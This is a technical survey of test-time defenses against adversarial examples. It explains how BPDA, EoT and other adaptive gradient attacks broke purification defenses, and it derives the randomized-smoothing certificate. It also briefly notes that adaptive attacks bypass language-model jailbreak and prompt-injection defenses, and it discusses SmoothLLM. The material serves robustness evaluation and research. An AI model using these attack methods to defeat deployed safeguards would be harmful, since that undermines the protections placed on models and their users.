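# Certified test-time defenses and why they survived adaptive attacks

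## Test-time defenses, adaptive attacks and certificates

A test-time defense protects a machine-learning model while it is in use, without retraining it. It changes the input, the model or the number of times the model runs. Some of these defenses clean an image before it reaches a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Others run the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the image and return the most common answer. Both are meant to stop attackers from causing errors by making small, calculated changes to an input.

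Researchers designed attacks that broke most of the defenses that clean the input. Randomized smoothing, the best-known way of voting over noisy copies of the input, has a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the answer, and the proof has held.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model answer wrongly. In the usual illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled it a gibbon.

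Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. Take one unit of a network that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, and let the weights have an average size of m. An attacker shifts every input value by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Every shift now pushes the sum the same way, and the sum moves by ε × m × n. A color image 224 pixels square has 150,528 input values, so with ε at 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01 the sum moves by about 10.5, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size does far less harm, because its pushes mostly cancel. A model can therefore do well on noisy images and still fail on calculated ones. (Other researchers have proposed other causes, such as memorization of the training data, and the matter is not settled.)

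### Budgets and how to measure them

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and allowed changes. Without a limit on changes, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier's new label would not show a flaw. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. The limit on changes is usually a budget, a maximum distance between the original input and the altered one.

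Three measures of distance between an input and its altered version matter here. The ℓ∞ distance ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The Hamming distance, which the image literature calls ℓ0, is the number of positions that changed, regardless of how much each one changed.

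| Change to the image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel brightens by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| One pixel brightens by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 permits only the first change, a Hamming budget of one pixel permits only the second, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 permits both.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the size of an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 on images. With brightness running from 0 to 255, it is enough to change one pixel by 255 (from black to white), 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. An ℓ2 guarantee may not cover attacks limited by a different measure. A common test on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images with 3,072 values each, lets the attacker change every value by up to 8/255. An attacker who changes every value by the full amount moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, so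 a guarantee up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 would not cover most such attacks.

Words have no brightness values to adjust, so Hamming distance is the natural choice of the three for text. "The service was good" and "the service was slow" differ in one word out of four but deserve different labels. Every budget assumes that a change within it leaves the correct answer the same. This assumption is safe for faint changes to photographs, but for text it can fail at a budget of one word. Inserting a word at the front also shifts all the others by one position, so some text certificates count insertions and deletions directly.

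An attack can refute a defense's robustness claim only if it stays within the claimed perturbation budget. For example, if a defense claims to withstand ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, a larger change that fools it may show that the claim is of little practical use, but does not make it false.

### White-box gradient attacks

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and exactly how the defense works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) withhold only the random values a defense draws at test time, and the attacker still knows their distribution. The reasoning comes from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which is that designers should assume the enemy knows the method.

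With that access the standard attack is a short loop, projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label y. The gradient of L with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and software computes it by working backward through the network. The attacker takes a small step of size α in that direction, pulls the image back inside the budget if the step has left it, and repeats:

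x(next) = Proj( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

Proj pulls the perturbed input back within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each pixel to its permitted range. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 rounds of gradient descent, depending on how many the attack needed to converge.

The most direct defense is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model the right answers to them. The model is fixed once training ends. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training cut a network's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the attack took only one step and was much weaker than the loop above.

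Test-time defenses either leave a model's training unchanged or add to it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) sorts the ones that run an optimization on each input into two kinds. Purification alters the input to remove adversarial changes before classification, while model adaptation alters the classifier's parameters or internal activations. These defenses are appealing because a model's owner can often add them without retraining the model. But gradients tend not to pass cleanly through the added steps, so a standard attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

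### BPDA and EoT

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying. If the attacker moves a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53, the rounded image stays the same and so does the loss. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. Adversarial examples may still exist, because moving a pixel past 0.55 changes the rounded image.

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for this case. The attacker runs the image through the real rounding step and the real classifier, and replaces the rounding with a smooth stand-in only when computing the gradient. A purifier is built to return something close to its input, so the simplest stand-in is a step that changes nothing. If g is the purifier and f the classifier, the attacker uses

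∇ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ f, evaluated at the purified image g(x).

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, instead of keeping the real purifier on the forward pass, the attack became many times less effective or failed outright.

BPDA also helps where a gradient exists but takes too much computation. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes its use against purifiers built on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise over many steps. Computing the exact gradient through all those steps takes a lot of time and memory, so the attacker computes it as if the purifier did nothing. Croce and colleagues warn that this approximation can be poor for procedures with many iterations. When BPDA fails against such a defense, the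 approximation may be the reason.

The second tool, Expectation over Transformation (EoT), handles randomized defenses. If a defense adds fresh noise to each image, the gradient from a single run depends on that run's noise, which changes on the next run. With EoT, the attacker runs the defense n times at each step, computes a gradient each time and follows the average. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method to make examples that keep fooling a classifier as the angle and viewpoint change, but the same averaging works for a defender's noise.

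*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests SAFER, a method that pools predictions over randomly altered views of each image. Its protection barely changed when an attacker using a substitute model switched from PGD to AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks. But it collapsed under an EoT attack that took the random alterations into account, so the paper limits its claims to attackers without access to the defended system.

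### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of a particular defense and targets the whole defended system. BPDA and EoT are techniques for building one, but the attacker must still judge which part of the defense to target and what loss to use. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used existing techniques to circumvent thirteen published defenses, nearly all of which had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. Those tests had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, but no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

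Some researchers still test against an attacker who does not know that the defense exists. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) generates its attacks on an undefended copy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and then switches on the defenses it compares. It argues that this setting is realistic because the model is public and the defense is not. That may describe many attackers today, but success in this setting gives little reason to expect the defense to last, and Carlini and colleagues had already called it an "absolute bare-minimum". *ATAC* (2025), which also defends CLIP, uses a harder test, with two attacks that have full access to its defense, one of which uses EoT. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass language model defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw forbidden output from a model, and against prompt injections,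 which are instructions hidden in material that the model processes.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

A defense that withstands a good adaptive attack may still fail against another, because robustness requires that no attack within the budget succeeds. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes two ways to measure robustness: constructing attacks, which gives an upper bound, and proving a lower bound. The paper also shows how far an upper bound can fall. Defensive distillation, a training-time defense, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the paper's three new attacks succeeded every time against the same defense.

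A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a specified set can alter the classifier's answer for that input.

The tester first attacks all 1,000 images. The classifier still answers correctly on 700 of them, so its robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under the attacks tried, is 70%. Its true accuracy under the worst possible attack within the budget is at most 70%, because it has already misclassified the other 300, either under attack or without one.

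Next the tester runs a certification procedure on the same classifier with the same budget. The procedure returns a correct answer and a certificate for 490 images, which gives a certified accuracy of 49%. The classifier's true robust accuracy is therefore at least 49%.

It therefore lies between 49% and 70%. The remaining 210 images are undecided because nobody has found an attack on them or proved that none exists. Certification methods that scale to large models are conservative and may fail to certify a safe image.

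Suppose a better attack then fools the classifier on another 120 images. The upper bound drops to 58%, but the lower bound stays at 49% under any later attack, because the proof already covers every change within the budget. If someone fooled the classifier on a certified image without exceeding the budget, the proof or the code would contain an error.

Randomized smoothing estimates its votes by sampling, so its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues set that chance at no more than 0.1% per image, or at most one wrong certificate per 1,000 images on average. Each certificate also covers only the image tested. A new image needs its own, and 49% is only an estimate of how often one will be available. Cohen and colleagues' headline result is coincidentally also 49%, the share of answers they certified as correct against any ℓ2 change smaller than 0.5 on 500 photographs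 from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. The same classifier was right on 67% of unattacked images.

Proofs about large neural networks are hard to obtain, so this report explains how one was obtained for a classifier of that size and why attacks built on BPDA and EoT haven't broken it. It also covers the accuracy lost, the many model runs each certificate requires, and whether the guarantees offered for language models are of the same kind. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of six defenses against jailbreaks, separates defenses that state a guarantee with a checkable precondition from those that only report test results. It puts SmoothLLM, which scrambles characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the responses, in the first group. SmoothLLM's certificate holds if changing a certain number of characters makes the attack fail. The proof for images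 requires only that the attacker stay within the budget, but SmoothLLM's also requires the attack to be fragile, which depends on the attack the attacker chooses.

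## Purification defenses and how adaptive attacks broke them

Purification and model adaptation have no certificates, so the evidence for them is that particular attacks failed. Some purifiers search for a nearby image that a second network scores as less suspicious. Others use a generative model, trained on ordinary pictures, to redraw the input without the attacker's changes. Model adaptation may instead add a correction to the values inside each layer of the classifier. All of these defenses run a new computation for each input, often over dozens of steps.

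That extra work made these defenses look strong. PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image, and the gradient through a chain of steps is a product with one factor per step. If each of 40 purification steps halves the gradient, about a trillionth of it remains. If each step multiplies it by 1.5, it grows about eleven million times. Numbers this small or large can cause numerical errors that leave PGD with a useless direction. Athalye and colleagues call these obfuscated gradients, a term that also covers gradients lost to rounding or scrambled by random noise. Model adaptation also complicates attacks, because an attacker who computes gradients on the classifier before it adapts is attacking a different model from the one that answers.

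### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine ICLR 2018 papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, leaving out two others that had proofs. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The team circumvented six of those seven completely and one partly, staying within the perturbation budget each paper had chosen.

Of the seven, PixelDefend is the most similar to later purifiers. It uses a generative model to look for a more probable image within a small distance of the input, on the theory that adversarial images are improbable. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. It dismissed an attack on the whole system because the gradient vanishes inside the generative model and the computation is expensive. BPDA avoids both problems, and Athalye and colleagues used it to cut the accuracy to 9%. Another defense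 randomly resizes and pads each image. The paper proposing it called an attack over a large set of random choices "computationally impossible", but an EoT attack cut the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

The two papers whose claims survived both used adversarial training, and the stronger defense kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not improve on the classifier alone.

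Designers learned from this, and the share of new defenses they tested with their own adaptive attacks rose from a third in 2018 to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen defenses, two of which worked much like randomized purifiers.

ME-Net deletes a random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers tested it with BPDA but did not average over the random deletions at each step of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced that attack, which left 35% accuracy, then averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions per step, which left 15%. Accuracy for an adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 32%. The same network reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, probably because the designers had trained the combined model on examples from their own weak attack.

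The other defense, Mixup Inference, blends each input with randomly chosen pictures and averages the classifier's answers. Its designers tested it by running many separate attacks and averaging the finished perturbations, which helps little when each attack has failed. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack itself, and accuracy under attack fell from roughly 57% to 43.9%, close to the classifier's 42.5% without any blending. The designers' own results had contained a clue, since an attacker who knew about the defense did hardly better than one who did not.

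### Nine defenses on CIFAR-10

Croce and colleagues ran the broadest test of defenses that optimize at test time. They attacked nine defenses, seven purifiers and two forms of model adaptation, with a method tailored to each. The attacks could change CIFAR-10 images by at most 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm, or 2/255 for closed-loop control. The table gives robust accuracy in percent and running time as a multiple of the undefended classifier's.

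| Defense | Type | Reported | Re-measured | Same classifier, no defense | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Adaptation | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | Adaptation | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| HD | Purification | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Purification | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Label consistency | Purification | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| ATLD+ | Purification | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
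| AID-purifier | Purification | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Contrastive reversal | Purification | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| ADP | Purification | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

The 34.5% for closed-loop control comes from a reproduction by Croce and colleagues, because the defense's designers had released no trained model. The designers had claimed 50%. Croce and colleagues also ran contrastive reversal on batches of 50 images instead of 512 to fit it on one graphics processor. The smaller batches could have weakened the defense, although the type of attack its designers used gave almost the same result at that size (63.9% against 63.8%).

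The column for the undefended classifier matters most. Five of the nine defenses were added to a classifier that was already substantially robust. Four of them reduced its robustness by between 1.0 and 5.5 points, and the fifth did not improve it. The other four defenses were added to classifiers with little or no robustness. Three of these gained under six points, and ADP gained 33.7. Running times depend on hardware and code, but a purifier that multiplies the time by 407 and loses a point of accuracy under attack is a poor choice on any machine.

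Some of the inflated figures arose because AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the classifier. Several designers ran AutoAttack on the undefended classifier and then tested the defended one on the images it returned. For SODEF, the undefended classifier had withstood AutoAttack on 53.9% of the images, so more than half of the test images were unaltered, and SODEF scored 60.9%. Croce and colleagues instead used the altered image in every case, whether or not it had fooled the undefended classifier, and SODEF scored 52.2%.

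Three of the nine cases show different ways in which the original tests went wrong.

The label-consistency purifier, by Shi, Holtz and Mishne, makes two altered copies of the input, for example by cropping or flipping, and adjusts the image to reduce the difference between the classifier's answers on them. This assumes that an attack makes the answers inconsistent. The adjustment takes five gradient steps and is repeated for eleven different limits on how far the image may move, and the purifier keeps the version with the lowest disagreement. With two copies each time, that comes to 110 forward and backward passes before the classifier gives its answer. Shi, Holtz and Mishne got their 51.0% by running a one-step attack on the undefended classifier and passing the attacked images to the defended one. In their own tests the one-step attack often did better than PGD, which should not happen,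 because PGD takes many such steps.

Croce and colleagues modified BPDA to average the gradients at all the images the purifier produces along the way, rather than use only the gradient at the final image. This pushes all those images toward a wrong answer. After 1,000 rounds, accuracy had fallen to 3.7%.

The anti-adversary defense of Alfarra and colleagues takes the classifier's first answer and moves the image two steps in the direction that makes the classifier more confident of it. Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat gets 51% for dog and 49% for cat. After the two steps, it may get 99% for dog. Apart from rare rounding effects, the label never changes, so the defense cannot correct the classifier's mistakes. But it makes the confidence score flat almost everywhere, which hinders attacks that use the score to track their progress.

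Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that uses only the model's predicted label. With up to 10,000 queries per image, it reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defense. A transferred gradient attack reduced both to 63.7%. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks and found no difference, but accuracy was 86.0% for both versions. Unattacked accuracy was 88.0%, so their attack had barely worked, probably because they used it wrongly or stopped it early.

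ADP, from Yoon, Hwang and Lee, adds random noise to the image and then removes noise in ten steps guided by a trained network. It does this ten times and averages the classifier's answers. The designers attacked it with BPDA plus EoT, treating the denoising as a step that does nothing when computing gradients. But each denoising step is an ordinary pass through a network, so standard software can compute its gradient exactly. Croce and colleagues used the exact gradient, averaged it over 200 random runs at each of ten attack steps, and measured 33.7% robust accuracy where the designers had reported 69.7%. Their attack was simpler than the designers' and took fewer steps.

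### Failed attacks counted as robustness

In all these evaluations, an attack failed on many images, and those images were counted as safe. But an attack may fail only because it is weak.

Athalye and colleagues proposed checks for whether an attack is working. An attack with no limit on how much it changes the image should always succeed, since it can replace the whole image. A larger perturbation budget should produce more successes. Attacks with many steps should beat single-step attacks, and attackers who can see the weights should beat those who can't. Random search should not find adversarial examples that gradient descent misses. Croce and colleagues add that an attack built for the defense should beat one built without it. The designers' own attacks on AID-purifier and contrastive reversal failed this check.

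These checks catch broken attacks, but passing them proves little. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked used adversarially trained detectors, one for each class. Its designers seemed to have done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues expected it to hold. But the loss used in the original attack wasted part of the attacker's budget on raising the scores of detectors that did not matter. With a better loss, the accuracy under attack of one version of the defense fell from 55% to 37%. They doubted that anyone could push it much lower, but said that without a certificate this was still a judgment.

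Athalye and colleagues also point out that making each attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust. Designers who lacked the computing power to attack their own system properly sometimes reported the result of a less demanding attack, and this became the main problem with the next generation of purifiers.

### Diffusion purification

DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) replaced ADP's small denoising networks with a full diffusion model. It adds Gaussian noise to the input for a set number of steps, enough to mask the attacker's changes, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. In theory, attacked and clean images become harder to tell apart statistically as the noise grows, so their denoised versions should come out alike. But too much noise also destroys the image. In experiments with five denoising steps, Lee and Kim found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based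 Adversarial Purification* (2023) that accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise grew, while accuracy under attack rose up to 200 steps of noise and then fell.

An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to store the intermediate results of every denoising step. On Lee and Kim's hardware, 40 gigabytes of memory held only 20 steps, and DiffPure uses dozens. Nie and colleagues knew that the attack had to go through the whole defense, and they avoided the memory limit with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backward instead of storing the steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. Under this attack, DiffPure seemed to classify a little over 70% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255.

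Lee and Kim instead computed the gradient through a shorter denoising process, which removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps and so fits in memory. They then tested the adversarial images they made with this gradient on the real defense. The gradient is approximate, but the shorter process resembles the one under attack. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with EoT was 74.4% when they used the adjoint method and 46.8% when they used the shorter process.

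GDMP, a related purifier, fell further. It kept 75.6% accuracy under BPDA, the attack its designers had used, but only 24.1% under the attack using the stand-in. GDMP also pulls each denoised image back toward the input to preserve its content. When Lee and Kim switched this feature off, accuracy under attack rose to 38.4%. When they guided the pull with a different measure of similarity, accuracy under attack dropped to 6.9%, although accuracy on clean images was 93.8%, the highest of the three versions. The pull plausibly hurts robustness because the input is the attacker's image, so pulling toward it restores some of what the noise had removed.

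They also found AutoAttack weaker than PGD with EoT against these purifiers. DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points more than under PGD. Against an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, AutoAttack is the stronger of the two. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) confirms the pattern but compares methods by their average accuracy over the two attacks. This overstates purification's robustness, since an attacker can choose the stronger attack. In Lee and Kim's results for one classifier size, the best adversarially trained model kept 66.0% under PGD and 63.4% under AutoAttack, while their own improved purifier kept 55.8% and 70.5%. The two averages are within two points of each other, but adversarial training leads by more than seven points when each method is judged by its worse result.

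Later re-evaluations all found the early figures too high, but by different amounts. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computes the exact gradient with checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed. It reports 56.0% for DiffPure, against a claimed 70.6%, and 41.0% for GDMP, against a claimed 90.1%. Lee and Kim's figures are lower for both defenses, although their gradient is only approximate. The settings may differ, but an exact gradient evidently does not make an attack strong if it falls short in other ways, such as the number of steps. *ADBM* (2024) criticizes both the stand-in and an earlier checkpointing attack as insufficient. Its own tests put DiffPure between 42.2% and 49.0%, depending on how many steps of noise the purifier adds.

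Memory limits are becoming less of a reason to avoid full-gradient attacks on purification defenses. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) introduces a way to compute exact gradients using constant memory, regardless of the number of purification steps. Time is still a constraint. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a first attack on a diffusion purifier left 69% accuracy, and the researchers concluded that it had not produced usable gradients. A second attack, on a weaker purifier with only nine denoising steps, reduced accuracy to about 28% but took two days on two high-end graphics processors.

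### Why randomness alone does not help

ME-Net, ADP and DiffPure all draw random numbers for each input. Many designers hoped this randomness would itself protect the model, because an attacker cannot know the draw in advance and a perturbation made for one draw might fail on the next.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) gives the simplest reason for doubt. Let T(x) be the randomly transformed input and f the classifier. Averaging over all the random draws gives

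F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

and F is an ordinary function with no randomness in it. For a given image it always returns the same scores. Each run of the defense is a noisy estimate of F, and an attacker who finds an image on which F is wrong has beaten the defense on average, whatever it draws next. EoT is a way of attacking F.

Suppose there are two classes, and a perturbation lowers the chance of a correct answer on a single run from 95% to 40%. Running the defense once per image still gives 40% correct answers, which may look like partial protection. With a majority vote over 100 runs, the right answer wins about 2% of the time, because voting makes the answer more stable even when it is wrong. Lee and Kim saw something similar with diffusion purifiers, where pooling up to 40 runs raised accuracy on clean images by as much as eight points but barely changed accuracy under attack.

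Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, went further and found that attackers don't need EoT against most of the defenses they studied, which include random cropping and random rescaling. These defenses had so little randomness that plain PGD, designed for deterministic models, was enough.

Adding more randomness runs into the trade-off they describe between robustness and invariance. A defended classifier is useful only if it gives the right answer whichever transformation the defense draws, so its designers usually train it on randomly transformed images until the transformation hardly affects it. But the classifier then also responds to the attacker's perturbation in the same way under every draw, so a perturbation made for one crop of the picture works for the others. The randomness protected the classifier only through its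 mistakes on transformed images, and training removes those mistakes.

Croce and colleagues measured the effect of randomness on contrastive reversal. Accuracy under attack was 56.4% with the random numbers fixed in advance and 58.4% with fresh ones. In slides for their own paper, Gao grants that randomness still makes black-box attacks harder, because an attacker who sees only outputs gets noisier information. That may help against some attackers, but it gives little protection against one who has the weights.

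Randomness can also make a purifier look less robust than it is. It sometimes gets an image wrong by chance, so counting any single error as a successful attack underestimates its accuracy. In *Keep It Real*, accuracy under attack varied between rounds and fell as low as 21.9%, so the 28% above is an average over roughly the last fifty rounds.

Randomized smoothing also averages over random noise, but its proof limits how much F can change when the input moves by a given distance.

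### What is still standing

Few of these defenses fell to zero accuracy. ADP has about 34% accuracy in two independent tests, by Croce and colleagues and by Lee and Kim. The classifier it protects gets nothing right without it. DiffPure keeps between 42% and 56%, depending on the test. These are large gains over no defense, and they show that purification removes some adversarial changes. But the figures are upper bounds, and DiffPure's has fallen a lot since the first tests.

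Adding a purifier to an already robust classifier can make it less robust. Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of two adversarially trained classifiers. The stronger one's robust accuracy fell from 69.0% to 58.2% with a moderate amount of noise and to 53.0% with twice as many noise steps. They also tested SODEF with its full gradient and got 49.3%, against 53.7% for the classifier alone, which agrees with Croce and colleagues that SODEF does slight harm.

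Designers have kept repairing the method. Lee and Kim's version purifies eight times in a row, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and pools ten such runs. It reached 55.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, nine points above DiffPure with the same classifier but below the best adversarially trained models. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 it beat those models, 83.6% to 78.8%, counting each defense's lower score under the two attacks. On ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it scored 42.2% against 39.1% for adversarial training, though the attack ran for only 20 iterations instead of 200. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet images was seven points higher. Classifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 4,700 passes through the diffusion model, 470 for each of the ten runs.

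The newer repairs are harder to judge because nobody outside the design teams seems to have attacked them at length. *NADD* (2026) amplifies the noise in a diffusion purifier, and its designers tested it with adaptive attacks that average 20 random runs per step. These attacks take a lot of computation, so they used 512 images, as Lee and Kim did. A figure near 50% from 512 images has a margin of error of about four points, so small differences between such papers mean little.

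*PurSAMERE* (2026) reports a much larger gain, with 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the best earlier purifier had 39.2% under the same attack. The attack is a form of BPDA, which can greatly overestimate a purifier's robustness. Lee and Kim's purifier scored 88.4% under BPDA with EoT, but 55.8% under an attack that used gradients through the stand-in process. PurSAMERE may hold up better, and its designers ran other attacks, but a BPDA result for a purifier needs to be checked with another type of attack.

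Adversarial training has kept most of its claimed robustness through many independent evaluations. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it becomes expensive as models grow, reduces accuracy on clean inputs, and gives a model trained against one kind of change little protection from another.

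## How randomized smoothing proves robustness

Randomized smoothing classifies an image x by a vote over noisy copies of it, which an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier, labels one by one. The noise is Gaussian, which means that every input value gets its own random shift, taken from a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ. The whole procedure amounts to a new classifier g, the smoothed classifier:

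g(x) = the class c for which P[ f(x + noise) = c ] is largest.

Let pA be the probability that f returns the most common class on a noisy copy of x, and pB the probability that it returns the runner-up. Both are defined over all possible noise, so we can only estimate them from a limited number of noisy copies.

Unlike the randomized purifiers, g has a guarantee, which comes from overlap between noisy images. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the noisy copies of a slightly altered image form a second cloud that mostly overlaps the first. Where the clouds overlap, f gets the same inputs and gives the same answers, so if it answers "cat" on 99% of the first cloud, it must also answer "cat" on much of the second. The proof calculates how far apart the clouds can be before another class could become f's most common answer.

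### Two earlier bounds

The first guarantee of this kind came from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a method for publishing statistics from a database without revealing much about any one record. The publisher adds noise, so that changing a record hardly changes the probability of any published result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Let P(x) be the probability that the noisy classifier returns a given class. With privacy parameters β and γ,

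P(x) ≤ e^β · P(x′) + γ

for every altered image x′ within the distance for which the defender chose the noise. The inequality stops the top class from losing too much and every other class from gaining too much. Together, these limits keep the top class in front whenever pA > e^(2β) · pB + (1 + e^β) · γ. (They averaged the network's scores instead of counting votes, but the argument is the same.)

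This was enough for the first certificates on ImageNet, but the bound is weak. The formula that links β and γ to Gaussian noise holds only for β up to 1, so the certified radius never exceeds about 0.57σ, even if the model gives every noisy copy the same label.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li et al., 2018) obtained a larger radius from Rényi divergence, a family of measures, indexed by an order k, of how much two probability distributions differ. For two Gaussian clouds whose centers are a distance d apart, the divergence of order k is k·d²/(2σ²). Running f on the noisy copies cannot increase the divergence, so the votes at x and x′ differ by at most that much. The paper then calculates the smallest divergence that could put a different class on top. If k·d²/(2σ²) is below this minimum, the answer cannot change.

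Suppose that σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. The privacy argument certifies a radius of about 0.28, and the divergence argument about 0.95. Cohen and colleagues proved a radius of 1.16 and showed that it is the largest anyone can certify from these three numbers alone.

### The theorem

Their theorem gives the certified radius as

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

If an attacker changes x by an ℓ2 distance of less than R, g returns the same class. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share back to z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

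The radius grows with the noise level and with the top class's lead over the runner-up. With σ at 0.5 and vote shares of 70% and 20%, R is about 0.34. If the runner-up had all of the remaining 30%, R would be about 0.26. The formula then shortens to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), because pB equals 1 − pA and the bell curve is symmetric.

The theorem still holds if the defender replaces pA with a lower bound and pB with an upper bound. The defender needs these bounds because nobody can calculate a neural network's exact vote shares.

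### The proof for two classes

Let x′ be an altered image at distance d from x, and let A be the class that g returns at x. The defender knows only that f returns A on at least a share pA of the noisy copies of x. Many base classifiers fit this description, and the proof finds the one that would return A on the smallest share of the noisy copies of x′.

Draw a line from x through x′, and let s be how far a noisy image z lies from x in the direction of that line. The chance of getting z as a noisy copy of x′, divided by the chance of getting it as a noisy copy of x, is

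exp( s·d/σ² − d²/(2σ²) ).

This ratio depends only on s. It is small for images on the far side of x from x′, and it grows toward x′ and beyond. When σ and d are both 0.5, a thin slice of images that contains 1% of the noisy copies of x contains about 4.5% of the noisy copies of x′ if the slice is around s = 1, but only about 0.2% if it is around s = −0.5.

Suppose that f returns A on the slice at s = 1 but not on the slice at s = −0.5. Swapping its outputs on the two slices leaves the vote share for A at x unchanged but lowers it at x′ by about 4.3 points. Repeating such swaps until none remain gives the worst base classifier, which returns A on a half-space, meaning everywhere on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the line, and the other class everywhere on the other side.

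Cohen and colleagues make this step rigorous with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Here, the test must decide from one noisy image whether the original was x or x′. By the lemma, the best possible test checks which side of a flat boundary the image falls on. Any base classifier is also a test of this kind, so it cannot distinguish noisy copies of x from noisy copies of x′ better than the flat-boundary test does.

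What remains is to count votes for the half-space. Along the line from x to x′, the noise is a one-dimensional bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. Since the half-space gets a share pA at x, its boundary must lie Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations from x in the direction of x′. Moving to x′ uses up d/σ of those standard deviations, so the vote share there is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ ).

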